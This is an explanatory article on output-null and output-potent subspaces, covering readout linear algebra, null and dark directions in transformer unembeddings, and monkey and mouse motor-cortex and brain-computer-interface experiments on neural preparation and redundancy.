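# Output-null and output-potent subspaces in neural network activations

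## What output-null and output-potent mean

Many of the motor cortex neurons that drive an arm movement become active well before the arm moves, which raises the question of why their early activity doesn't move the arm.

Neuroscientists call a change in a neural population's activity output-potent if it alters what a later stage receives, and output-null if it does not. The later stage can be a set of muscles, another brain area or a layer of an artificial network, and the mapping from the population's activity to that stage's input is called the readout. A common explanation for how activity can build up while the arm stays still is that the muscles respond to only some combinations of the neurons' activity, and the buildup occurs in output-null combinations. Churchland, describing a modelling study in *Motor Networks* (2024), gives two conditions under which this kind of preparation is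 useful: inputs must be able to change the network's activity without immediately changing its output, and the network's own dynamics must later turn that activity into movement.

Interpretability researchers apply the same distinction to language models. They ask which directions in a model's activations have little or no effect on its output, and whether the model uses them for anything.

### Row space, null space and projection

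The activity of a population of n units can be written as a vector x of n numbers. A linear readout with m outputs is an m-by-n matrix W, and the output is y = Wx. Each output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, with weights given by one row of W.

The null space of W is the set of all x for which Wx = 0. The row space is the set of all weighted sums of the rows of W, or all vectors of the form Wᵀz. MathWorks' *four fundamental subspaces of linear algebra corrected* (2016) gives these definitions and adds that the two spaces are orthogonal and together span the whole n-dimensional space. They are orthogonal because if Wx = 0, then x has a dot product of zero with every row of W, and so with every weighted sum of rows.

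Any vector of activity x therefore splits in exactly one way into a part in the row space and a part in the null space. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the matrix P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W projects x onto the row space. Px is the output-potent part, x − Px is the output-null part, and the output depends only on Px. Changes in activity split in the same way. The dimensions of the two spaces add up to n, the number of units, so a readout with fewer outputs than units must have a nonzero null space. Motor cortex has far more neurons than an arm has muscles, so a linear readout from those neurons to the muscles would have a large null space.

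If two neurons produce the output y = x₁ + x₂ and both start at 3, then y = 6. Moving from (3,3) to (5,1) is a change of (2,−2), which is output-null because y stays at 6. Moving from (3,3) to (5,5) is a change of (2,2), which is output-potent because y rises to 10. Both changes have the same length, about 2.83. An experimenter who recorded only the first neuron would see it go from 3 to 5 in both cases and could not tell which change affected the output. Null and potent describe combinations of activity across neurons, not individual neurons. If the first neuron rises to 5 and the second stays at 3, the change is (2,0), which is the sum of a potent part, (1,1), and a null part, (1,−1). The output rises by 2, entirely because of the potent part.

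A second reader of the same two neurons might receive x₁ − x₂. The move to (5,1) changes its input from 0 to 4, while the move to (5,5) leaves it at 0. The move that is null for the muscle is therefore potent for this reader, and vice versa. A brain area that received both the sum and the difference would have no null space. Calling a direction "null" is thus incomplete without naming the reader. In a network with feedback, a change that is null now can also feed into activity that is potent a little later.

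### Exact, effective and per-input null directions

Most readouts are less tidy than a plain sum, and amplify some directions strongly, some weakly and some hardly at all. The singular value decomposition puts the directions in order. It writes any matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The vectors v, called the singular directions, are perpendicular directions of activity, each of length one. The vectors u are perpendicular patterns of output. Wx is the sum of the patterns u, each multiplied by its singular value σ and by how far x extends along the matching v. W turns a sphere of activity changes with radius one into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have the singular values as their lengths.

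For y = x₁ + x₂, the strongest singular direction is (1,1)/√2, with a singular value of √2. The other is (1,−1)/√2, with a singular value of zero. Moving from (3,3) to (5,5) covers a distance of about 2.83 along the strongest direction, so the output changes by 2.83 × √2 ≈ 4.

A singular value of zero is the exact sense of "null". The readout loses any change along such a direction, however large.

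Suppose next that the readout has a second output, y₂ = 0.01(x₁ − x₂). The smaller singular value is now about 0.014 instead of zero, so the readout no longer has an exact null space. Yet the move from (3,3) to (5,1) changes y₂ by only 0.04. Researchers call a set of such weakly amplified directions an effective null space. Using the term requires deciding how small a singular value must be to count and checking that the small effect is negligible for what happens next. For example, if a later mechanism triggers whenever y₂ passes 0.02, the move from (3,3) to (5,1) triggers it.

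In a nonlinear network, the output-null directions can depend on the input. Suppose the output is y = x₁x₂. At (3,3), a small step along (1,−1) to (3.1, 2.9) lowers the output only from 9 to 8.99. The step has no first-order effect, meaning no effect proportional to its size, but it does have an effect proportional to the square of its size. A larger step in the same direction, to (5,1), lowers the output to 5. The direction with no first-order effect also changes, and at (5,1) it is (5,−1). For a general network, W is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's rates of change with respect to each unit at a particular input. Its null space contains the directions that are output-null at that input for small steps.

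These senses differ enough to cause confusion. A direction that is exactly null for a linear readout is null for every input and every size of change, whereas a direction that is null for one input may be strongly potent for another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current work on null directions in language models concerns transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds to a subspace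 stays there until another layer removes it, which is why the paper compares the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth.

The two main kinds of layer are MLP layers, which work on one position at a time, and attention layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which reads from the stream at one position and writes to it at another. In a model that predicts the next token, a head can't read from positions later than the one it writes to, so information passes from earlier positions to later ones.

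Each of these components has its own null space. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. A matrix that maps a 768-dimensional stream to 64 dimensions has an exact null space of at least 704 dimensions. Most of the stream therefore has no effect on that matrix's output, though other heads read from other parts of it.

A language model turns the last layer's output into a prediction in three steps. The final normalization rescales the output vector. The unembedding, a large matrix, turns the rescaled vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When interpretability researchers refer to a null space in a language model without specifying the matrix, they generally mean the null space of the unembedding.

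### What can be null to the unembedding

Motor cortex has a null space because it has more neurons than there are muscles to control. The unembedding matrix instead has more outputs than inputs. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens. If 768 of its rows are linearly independent, only the zero vector maps to zero, so the matrix need not have an exact null space. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) were therefore surprised that training leaves some directions with singular values close to zero.

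One study defines an effective null space as the span of the last k singular directions, with k = 12 for the small GPT-2 and k = 40 for Llama 2 7B, which has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, instead uses the last 5% of directions, about 205 in Llama 2 7B, and calls their span the dark subspace, by analogy with dark matter. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) keeps the 5% cutoff and splits any residual-stream vector by orthogonal projection into a dark part and the rest. The dark part has little effect on the output of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer as if it were the last. Llama 2 7B can thus have 40 "null" dimensions under the first definition or about 205 under the 5% cutoff, and none of them need be exactly null.

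Two exact cases come from the steps around the unembedding. One is in the softmax, where the probability of token t is exp(ℓₜ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓₛ) over all tokens s. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c), so the factor cancels. A change that raised all logits equally would be potent for the logits but null for the prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, therefore removes the shared part of the logits before computing singular directions.

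The other case is in the normalization. Many models, GPT-2 among them, use LayerNorm:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β.

Here m(x) is the average of the vector's coordinates and Var(x) is their variance, ε is a tiny constant, γ and β are learned, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Adding the same number to every coordinate of x changes neither x − m(x) nor the variance, so that direction is exactly null. In GPT-2, each layer's input also passes through a LayerNorm, so the direction doesn't affect what any layer computes either. Llama and Qwen models lack this null direction because they use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average. Cancedda, Stolfo and colleagues, and Xu all multiply γ into the unembedding before computing singular directions, because the model never applies the unembedding without γ.

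It is hard to tell whether the small logit changes produced within an effective null space are unimportant, because the softmax makes the size of a logit change a poor guide to its effect on the probabilities. Xu uses the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___", for which a model might give "cup" and "glass" similar probabilities. Suppose each has a probability of 50%. Raising all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits by 0.5 moves the logit vector a distance of about 112 but leaves every probability unchanged. Raising the logit for "cup" by 0.5 and lowering the one for "glass" by 0.5 moves the vector only about 0.7, but changes their probabilities to 73% and 27%.

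Removing the shared part of the logits takes care of the first of those changes but not of the general problem. Write δₜ for the change in token t's logit, pₜ for its probability and V for the number of tokens. Xu compares two sums over all pairs of tokens:

D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)² and 2F = Σ pₜpₛ (δₜ − δₛ)².

D is the squared distance that the logits move, apart from any shared shift. F approximates, for small changes, how much the predicted distribution moves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Almost every pair of tokens in D includes implausible next tokens, while F gives nearly all its weight to pairs of plausible ones. Along a single singular direction, the singular value cancels out of the ratio F/D. A small singular value therefore means that the vocabulary as a whole differs little along that direction, but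 the few plausible next tokens may still differ along it. The total effect shrinks with the singular value and is absent at exactly zero, but when the value is small and nonzero, only measuring the predictions can show how much they change.

F depends on the probabilities and therefore on the input, which returns us to the per-input sense. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix of the hidden state, which gives the rate at which the predicted distribution changes along each direction for one input. If three tokens held all the probability, at most two independent directions of the normalized final vector, out of 768 in a small GPT-2, could affect the prediction to first order. The other directions would be null for that input, even if the unembedding had no exact null space. When the matrix is averaged over many inputs, a direction remains null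 only if it is null for practically all of them.

Normalization can also make a direction null at a particular input. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so doubling the final vector leaves the output unchanged, except for the effect of the tiny constant ε. The vector's own direction is therefore null at that input, even if the unembedding on its own amplifies that direction more than any other.

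An argument about steering vectors also uses the per-input sense. Researchers add these vectors to a middle layer to change a model's answers, for example to make them more polite or formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, observe that adding any vector from the Jacobian's null space to a steering vector leaves the output the same to first order, with an error that grows as the square of the steering strength. They conclude that the model's behaviour cannot identify a single correct vector. The algebra is sound, but its application to real models is less secure. The argument requires the Jacobian's rank to be less than the width of the residual stream. A map to a much larger vocabulary does not guarantee this, so they appeal to the Jacobian's low effective rank. However, they estimate the null space's dimension from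 the covariance of activations instead of from the Jacobian, and covariance shows where activity varies but not which variations leave the output unchanged.

### How a direction null to the unembedding can still matter

The unembedding is one reader among many, and the last. A component of the residual stream that it ignores can still change what a model writes by three routes:

1. Later layers. A component written at layer 5 stays in the stream, and the layers after it can read it and write something potent in response. The unembedding's null space puts no limit on what those layers read.
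2. Later token positions. Attention heads at later positions can read the component and bring its content forward, or use it to decide where to attend. Cancedda suspected that models might keep long-range information in the dark subspace, out of the way of the next-token prediction, and found that its main use was for attention sinks, tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing useful to fetch.
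3. The normalization scale. A component can add nothing to any logit directly and still make the final vector longer. The normalization then divides everything by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the prediction less confident, as Stolfo and colleagues showed for a small group of neurons.

A component in a middle layer can affect the prediction through all three of these routes. After the last layer, no further layer or later position uses the vector, so only the normalization scale remains. An experimenter can remove this route too by holding the scale at its original value while changing the vector. Any remaining effect on the prediction must then have passed through the unembedding, along directions that were only approximately null.

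## Recordings from motor cortex during preparation and movement

Most of the evidence on how the brain prepares a movement comes from the delayed-reach task. A monkey sees a target, keeps its hand still for up to about a second, and reaches when a go signal appears. Primary motor cortex (M1) and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) become active during the wait. Both project to the spinal cord and to each other, yet the arm muscles stay inactive until after the go signal.

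The review *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* reports that, during the delay before the go signal, the population settles into a different region of its possible states for each reach, and that its position within that region at the go signal correlates with the reaction time on that trial. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* reported that these preparatory events occur regardless of how the movement starts. This addressed the concern that the imposed delay creates the activity, since animals don't normally wait for a cue to move. Earlier attempts to find the same activity in reaches without a delay had given mixed results.

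### Threshold, gate and gain

Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, found that the reach for which a neuron fired most during preparation was rarely the one for which it fired most during movement. This is evidence against the oldest explanation for why the arm stays still during preparation, which is that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to cross the threshold for moving the muscles. That explanation predicts that a neuron that fires most while the monkey prepares a rightward reach will also fire most during that reach. It is roughly right for some eye movements.

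A second possibility is an inhibitory gate, which blocks the output until it is time to move. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, describe such a gate for saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes. Omnipause neurons in the brainstem hold the eyes still until these neurons stop firing. Nobody has found an equivalent for the arm in M1. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* found no clear class of gating neurons, but notes that such neurons might be rare, hard to record from, or active only in certain tasks.

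Inhibition increases in human motor cortex during preparation, but it does not seem to act as a gate that holds back movement. If it did, people with stronger inhibition should react more slowly. *Selective Suppression of Local Interneuron Circuits in Human Motor Cortex* instead found that stronger suppression of the pathway from cortex to spinal cord was associated with slightly faster reactions.

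Another possible explanation is that preparatory activity is a gain signal rather than a movement command. It would set how strongly another signal, such as visual motion, drives the movement, so it could rise during preparation without causing movement as long as the other signal is absent. Darlington and Lisberger favour this explanation for one kind of eye movement. They consider null dimensions a better explanation for the arm, because neurons in M1 and PMd are only one or two synapses away from the spinal neurons that drive the muscles, which makes it hard to keep cortical activity from reaching the muscles.

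The connections to the muscles stay the same and the changes in firing cancel out at the muscles, so the null-space explanation needs no gate or change of gain.

### A readout fitted during movement

These explanations make different predictions about a readout of muscle activity that is fitted during arm movement and then applied to preparatory activity. If preparatory activity is output-null, the readout should predict almost no muscle activity. If a gate is blocking output-potent activity, or if the activity is a gain signal with nothing yet to act on, the readout can predict muscle activity that doesn't occur.

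Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, ran this test on two monkeys that made straight and curved reaches after a delay. They recorded neurons in M1 and PMd along with the electrical activity of the arm muscles. They then simplified both sets of recordings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Six dimensions summarized the neurons and three summarized the muscles. The model was

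M = WN,

where N holds the six neural signals over time, M the three muscle signals, and W is a 3-by-6 matrix of weights. They fitted W by linear regression on data from the movement period only. A matrix of this shape with independent rows has three output-potent dimensions and three output-null ones.

The next step was to project the activity from the delay period onto each set of dimensions and compare how much it varied in the two. Most of the variation lay in the null dimensions, and the readout predicted very little muscle activity. The variation in the potent dimensions could have had a real but harmless effect on the spinal cord, or it could have come from an error in the estimate of W.

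Kaufman and colleagues also applied the method to communication between brain areas, with PMd activity as N and M1 activity as M. Preparatory activity is weaker in M1 than in PMd. They report that the null space largely explains this drop, because much of PMd's preparatory activity falls in patterns that are null for M1. Some preparatory activity does appear in M1, so the separation between the areas is incomplete, and this remaining activity must still be kept from affecting the muscles. The two areas also project to each other, and the regression can't separate PMd's effect on M1 from M1's effect on PMd.

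The result seems to conflict with older work. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced the population vector, which is the sum of the neurons' preferred directions of movement, each weighted according to the neuron's firing rate. This sum is also a linear readout. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on the Kaufman paper, notes that during a delay the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming reach. Some preparatory activity must then have been potent for that readout.

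Part of the disagreement may be only apparent, because Georgopoulos's readout gives a direction and Kaufman's gives muscle activity, and a pattern can be potent for one and null for the other. But Lebedev also points out that Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen during the delay, whereas Georgopoulos's monkeys could look at the target. This could matter because gaze direction and attention both affect firing in PMd. In Kaufman's task, the conflict between where the monkey looked and where it was about to reach might have shifted the neurons' tuning during the delay. The null dimensions might then reflect gaze and attention instead of a way of preventing movement. Georgopoulos's data might equally be confounded, if the monkeys looked at the target both before and during the reach. Lebedev suggests forcing the monkeys to fixate throughout, including during the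 reach.

### Separate dimensions for preparation and movement

Kaufman's result concerns only the dimensions that drive the muscles. Most activity during a movement is also output-null, so preparation could use some of the same dimensions as movement without using the few output-potent ones. Kaufman and colleagues interpreted their data this way. Elsayed and colleagues asked whether preparation and movement share any dimensions.

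They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during reaches to eight targets, and compared 300 milliseconds of preparation with 300 milliseconds around the movement. They first tested whether pairs of neurons that responded alike during preparation also responded alike during movement. The correlations from preparation explained only about 10% of the variation in the correlations from movement (R² of 0.11 and 0.09). Most neurons were active in both periods and few were strongly active in only one, so separate groups of neurons for preparation and movement did not explain this result.

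They then applied PCA to each period separately and computed an alignment index:

A = (preparatory variance captured by the top ten movement components) / (preparatory variance captured by the top ten preparatory components).

The index is one when the two periods use the same dimensions and zero when their dimensions are perpendicular. It was close to zero for both monkeys.

A low index is weak evidence of separation by itself, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The average squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is 1/n, so with 100 neurons the angle is typically within about six degrees of 90. Ten random dimensions would capture on average only 10% of the variance of any activity in those 100 neurons. But real neurons are correlated, and their activity fills far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so chance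 overlap is higher than this. Elsayed and colleagues therefore drew random sets of dimensions in a way that followed the covariance of their own data. In M1 and PMd, these random sets overlapped more than the preparatory and movement dimensions did, and the same held in earlier recordings with many more kinds of reach.

None of the four motor cortex models examined reproduced the near-complete separation between preparatory and movement dimensions found in the monkeys. Three of them kept preparatory activity out of the output dimensions but placed it fully or partly inside the space used for movement. Being output-null is therefore a weaker condition than this separation. The two sets of dimensions are still linked, and a simple linear transformation describes how activity flows from the preparatory dimensions to the movement dimensions just before the arm moves.

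Larger-scale recordings in mice show a similar result. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, recorded 15,406 units in 51 brain regions while mice stood still, watched a moving visual stimulus, and licked a spout when it sped up. In the areas that accumulated visual evidence, the evidence and the preparation for licking shared patterns of population activity that were distinct from those during the lick. The preparatory activity collapsed as the movement began. Most regions contained neurons that responded to small changes in the stimulus's speed, but the brainstem nuclei that control the mouth and tongue did not.

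This separation complicates the test with the fitted readout, because regression can determine weights only for directions along which the training data vary. Suppose that two neurons always rise and fall together during movement, so that x₁ = x₂, and that the muscle actually follows y = 2x₁. The formula y = x₁ + x₂ fits the movement data equally well, and a regression that penalizes large weights will return it instead. If the activity then changes by (1,−1) during preparation, the fitted readout predicts no effect, while the true connections would raise the output by 2. If a gate blocked that output, the arm would stay still, as the fitted readout predicts, but the gate would be the cause. A readout fitted only to movement data is therefore weaker evidence against a gate when the directions of preparatory and movement activity overlap less.

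### Eye movements and the case for gain

The same test can give the opposite result. Darlington and Lisberger recorded 146 neurons in the part of the frontal eye fields that helps control smooth pursuit, the slow eye movement that follows a moving object. Two monkeys looked at a stationary spot and then tracked a target. In some blocks of trials the target always moved in the same direction, so the monkeys could prepare. Many neurons steadily increased their firing while the eyes were still.

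Darlington and Lisberger fitted a linear readout to eye velocity in trials with eight directions of motion, and checked that it also predicted eye velocity in the single-direction blocks (r² = 0.85). They then applied it to the period when the monkeys were looking at the stationary spot. On simulated single trials assembled from the separately recorded neurons, the readout predicted a mean eye speed of 2.9 degrees per second, on average in the direction of the coming target motion, even though the eyes weren't moving. It should have given zero if preparation were output-null. The main directions of preparatory and pursuit activity were about 65 degrees apart, whereas two random directions among the 160 units in each simulated population would be close to 90 degrees apart.

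Their explanation is that this area sets a gain. In simplified form, the eye velocity is

y = g(x)v,

where v is the visual motion signal and g(x) is a gain that depends on the area's activity x. If nothing on the screen moves, v is zero and so is y, whatever the activity. Every direction of x is null at that moment, but the same directions become potent once the target moves. This is an extreme case of null directions that depend on the input, and a fixed linear readout cannot represent it.

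To test the idea, Darlington and Lisberger moved the target for 50 milliseconds while the monkeys were waiting. The motion was always the same, but the eyes responded more strongly to it later in the wait, when preparatory firing was higher. The response was also stronger when the monkeys expected a fast target, at 3.02 degrees per second compared with 2.27 when they expected a slow one. These measurements come from separate sessions with the same two monkeys, so they show that gain and firing change in parallel, but not that the firing causes the change in gain.

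Two facts are hard to reconcile with a pure gain account. Electrical stimulation of the area produces smooth eye movements, which should not happen if the area's output only multiplies a visual signal. Darlington and Lisberger suspect that stimulation drives the brainstem unnaturally. Humans and monkeys can also start pursuit without visual motion under certain conditions, so something other than motion on the retina must sometimes supply v.

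Darlington and Lisberger propose that motor systems mix mechanisms in different proportions, with a gate prominent for saccades, gain for pursuit and null dimensions for reaching, so they don't reject Kaufman's account of the arm. Even reaching may involve more than null dimensions. Some interneurons in the spinal cord, one synapse away from the neurons that drive the muscles, also change their firing before an arm movement. Whatever causes this change is null for the muscles but not for the spinal cord, and the cortex could be adjusting the gain of spinal reflexes.

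### Null activity while the arm is moving

Output-null dimensions are also useful during movement. Suppose a muscle's activity rises and then falls, passing through the same level twice. The output is the same at both moments, but it then rises in one case and falls in the other. If the cortex generates each moment's activity from the activity just before it, it must be in different states at the two moments, and the difference must lie in output-null dimensions.

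Ames and Churchland (2019), in *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*, measured trajectory tangling, which is how often similar states lead in different directions. While two monkeys turned a pedal by hand, the tangling index averaged 2,296 and 4,392 for their muscles, compared with 420 and 430 for the M1 neurons that drive the moving arm. Besides the muscle commands, M1 activity thus contains information that helps distinguish one moment from another.

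M1 on each side of the brain mostly controls the opposite arm. But when Ames and Churchland recorded 1,150 units from both hemispheres, most were active whichever arm was pedalling. They could predict the pedalling arm's muscle activity about as well from the hemisphere on the same side as from the opposite hemisphere. Yet the resting arm barely moved.

As with preparation and movement, the signals for the two arms occupied different dimensions. In the two monkeys, five principal components computed while one arm pedalled captured 65% and 69% of the variance in other trials with the same arm, but only 7% and 2% when the other arm pedalled. A linear decoder trained to predict one arm's muscle activity, using only data from when that arm was moving, also predicted little activity when the arm rested.

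As in the two-neuron example, a decoder trained on right-arm movements tends to put little weight on dimensions used only for the left arm, so its low output when the left arm moves is weak evidence about the wiring. Ames and Churchland also trained decoders on both arms, so the weights had to fit the resting arm too. These decoders did better, though they still predicted slightly more activity in the resting arm than its muscles showed. At least one linear readout can therefore come close to separating the arms, whether or not the spinal cord uses it.

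Chance is a larger concern for the separation between the arms than for the separation between preparation and movement. Five random dimensions would capture only about 1% of the variance in a population of 533 or 617 units, the numbers recorded in the two monkeys, compared with the observed 7% and 2%. This baseline is too simple for correlated neurons, but it shows that small overlap alone is not evidence of a dedicated mechanism. Ames and Churchland similarly argue that if learning gave neurons random preferences for the two arms, the signals for the two arms would be nearly orthogonal without anything enforcing it. A downstream readout could still benefit from the separation.

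### The same force with different activity

When a monkey switches arms, it also switches muscles, so almost any theory predicts that M1 activity will change. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) kept the output as simple as they could. Two monkeys pushed forward on a fixed handle. Their force set the height of a Pac-Man icon, which they used to catch a path of dots scrolling across the screen. The paths required 11 or 12 different force profiles, including constant forces, slow and fast ramps, and sine waves of up to 3 hertz.

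The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other. Although the task involved force in a single direction, activity was much more complex in M1 than in the motor units, each of which is one spinal motor neuron with the muscle fibres it controls. Four principal components accounted for 90% of the variance in the motor units, whereas M1 needed more than 75. A linear readout of M1 still recovered the force almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.96, but the dimension it used captured at most 13% and 7% of the population's variance.

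A readout with one output has only one potent dimension, so the task itself partly explains why most of the population's activity was null. It doesn't explain why M1 used so many of the null dimensions. The proposed explanation is that M1 has several subskills, meaning different ways of computing a force, and uses largely different dimensions for each. For example, tracking a slowly changing target requires continual error correction, while producing a fast sine wave requires a learned template. Activity for constant forces and for fast sine waves shared few dimensions, with alignment indices of 0.14 and 0.35, although the forces covered a similar range.

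The clearest evidence comes from an inverted version of the game, in which pushing harder moved Pac-Man down. The researchers also flipped the dot paths, so the monkeys had to produce the same forces over time as before. Only the control problem changed, in that an error that had required more force now required less. M1 activity traced out similar shapes in the two versions, but in different locations and partly different dimensions. A single readout decoded force in both versions, with R² values of 0.96 and 0.97, and captured at most 8.7% and 5.0% of the variance. Most of the difference in activity between the versions was therefore null for force.

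The forces matched closely but not exactly. To test whether the small differences could explain the change in M1 activity, Amematsro and colleagues gradually changed the game for one monkey until it needed 67% more force to lift Pac-Man to the same height. The force changed far more than it had between the normal and inverted games, but M1 activity changed much less. The neurons might instead have responded to what was on the screen, since the inverted game used dots of a different colour. The researchers can't rule this out but think it unlikely, because in earlier work the activity stayed the same when different visual cues were used for the same reach.

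Their data also show that small signals are not necessarily output-null. They broke the activity down into about 25 factors, patterns that were active at some times and silent at others. No factor accounted for more than 6.3% of the captured variance, yet when they removed one group of factors from the decoder, it could no longer properly reconstruct slowly rising forces.

Researchers have suggested more and more uses for null activity. Darlington and Lisberger cite evidence that during a reach, M1 first processes visual feedback in null dimensions, and that PMd uses them when a monkey adapts to a force that pushes its hand off course. Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, trained monkeys to reach against such a force and found that changes in preparatory activity tracked what the animals had learned. Churchland regards preparation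 as a special case of a broader strategy that may also help correct and cancel movements. The network study *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* proposes that preparation helps only if driving the movement entirely by inputs would be inefficient.

The breadth of this list also calls for care, because in a large population with few outputs, almost any signal unrelated to the output will be mostly null. Finding a signal in the null space shows that it could be present without disturbing the movement, but showing that it has a particular function requires other evidence, such as its relation to reaction time or learning.

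### From correlation to connection

All of these studies infer the readout from recordings. Lebedev objects that regression weights need not correspond to connections. Neurons and muscles could vary together because both receive a common input, and M1 neurons do correlate with arm muscles even when averaging muscle activity around their spikes reveals no short-latency connection. Even if a readout predicts held-out reaches, that only shows it describes that kind of reach well. Decoders trained on one task, such as forward walking, often fail on a very different one, such as backward walking.

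Ames and Churchland likewise caution against reading the weights as anatomical connections. A neuron can have a large weight in the muscle-potent dimensions without projecting to the spinal cord, for instance because it drives other neurons that do. A neuron that does project there can carry output-null signals if those signals cancel across all the output neurons. An experimenter who records a few hundred neurons samples only some of those output neurons, so they cannot check the cancellation directly.

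Recordings also do not establish which readout of M1 activity matters. Kaufman's null space is null for three summary signals from the arm muscles, and Amematsro's is null for the force on a handle. The same patterns may be potent for M1's other targets. Brain–computer interfaces remove this uncertainty because the experimenter chooses the readout. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, for example, a known matrix converts ten neural signals into the two-dimensional velocity of a cursor, which leaves eight dimensions that are null for the cursor by construction. Experiments on the cerebellum instead measure the effect of neurons on movement.

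## Brain experiments in which the readout is known or measured

A brain–computer interface (BCI) converts the firing of recorded neurons into cursor movement using a formula that the experimenter wrote, so the experimenter can calculate its null space directly instead of estimating it by regression. For the brain's own readouts, experimenters can observe what happens to a movement when some of the neurons stop firing.

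### Six predictions about null activity

In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig and colleagues recorded 85–94 units at a time from M1 in three macaques. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets by changing their neural activity, while their arms stayed still. The researchers reduced each recording to ten factors, which captured the main ways in which the neurons rose and fell together. Every 45 milliseconds they computed the cursor's velocity as

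vₜ = Avₜ₋₁ + Bzₜ + c,

where zₜ holds the ten factors and vₜ the horizontal and vertical velocity. Activity enters the formula only through B, a 2-by-10 matrix. A change Δz with BΔz = 0 therefore affects neither the current velocity nor any later one. Counted in individual units instead of factors, the null space would have 83 to 92 dimensions, but earlier experiments had found that activity cannot readily leave the space of the ten factors, so the researchers studied the eight null dimensions inside it.

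Many activity patterns produce the same cursor movement, and the researchers wanted to know which ones the monkeys use. In each session, the monkey first used an intuitive map for 200–400 trials. The researchers then shuffled the factors before applying the formula, which changed the potent dimensions, and the monkey had 400–600 trials to learn this second map. The researchers predicted the null activity under the second map in six ways, using the activity under the first map and the potent activity under the second.

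Some of the predictions came from work on muscles, where the same problem arises because many combinations of muscle activity produce the same arm movement. People tend to choose combinations that save energy. They also tend to correct only variations that affect the task, a strategy called minimal intervention.

| Hypothesis | Null activity it predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | The pattern that needs the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
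| Uncontrolled, uniform | Any pattern within the neurons' firing range, all equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal deviation | The pattern closest to a fixed baseline | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | Any null activity from the first map, whatever the cursor was doing | 23.8% |
| Persistent strategy | The activity for the same cursor direction under the first map, with only its potent part corrected | 17.4% |
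| Fixed distribution | The null activity that accompanied the same potent activity under the first map | 13.4% |

The error compares predicted and observed histograms of null activity, with 0% for a perfect match and 100% for no overlap. The fixed distribution hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions. Because the data were limited, even a perfect hypothesis would have had an error of about 6.7%. The researchers estimated this figure by predicting half of the observed null activity from the other half.

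The fixed distribution hypothesis also had the lowest error of the six hypotheses for average null activity, but it leaves some of that activity unexplained. Its error was 23.5 spikes per second, more than three times the estimated minimum of 6.9.

One worry is that most dimensions were null under both maps, so the monkeys had no reason to change their activity there. Hennig and colleagues therefore looked separately at the dimensions that were potent under the first map and null under the second. Under the second map, the variance in these dimensions should collapse if the brain saves spikes and grow if the brain stops controlling them. The variance fell slightly, by an amount closest to the fixed distribution prediction, and the average activity did not move toward the energy-saving patterns.

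Even in this design, one part of the readout was inferred. The main analysis used an estimate of the monkey's internal model of how its neural activity moves the cursor, because a monkey can control the cursor well even when that model is slightly wrong. The results were similar when the researchers used the true map from activity to cursor movement, so they do not depend on this estimate.

### How free null activity is

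Perpendicular dimensions can still be statistically linked. Suppose that the output of two neurons is x₁ + x₂ and that the network only produces the patterns (3,3), (5,5) and (8,2). The null quantity x₁ − x₂ is then always 0 when the output is 6, but can be 0 or 6 when the output is 10. The network could therefore use x₁ − x₂ to store one bit of information only while the output is 10. This restriction comes from the network's limited set of patterns, since the readout allows any value of x₁ − x₂.

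Hennig and colleagues similarly conclude that the size of a null space in M1 sets an upper limit on what the population could compute without affecting its output, and that the link between null and potent activity lowers this limit. This link could, for example, make it harder to plan the next movement without disturbing the current one.

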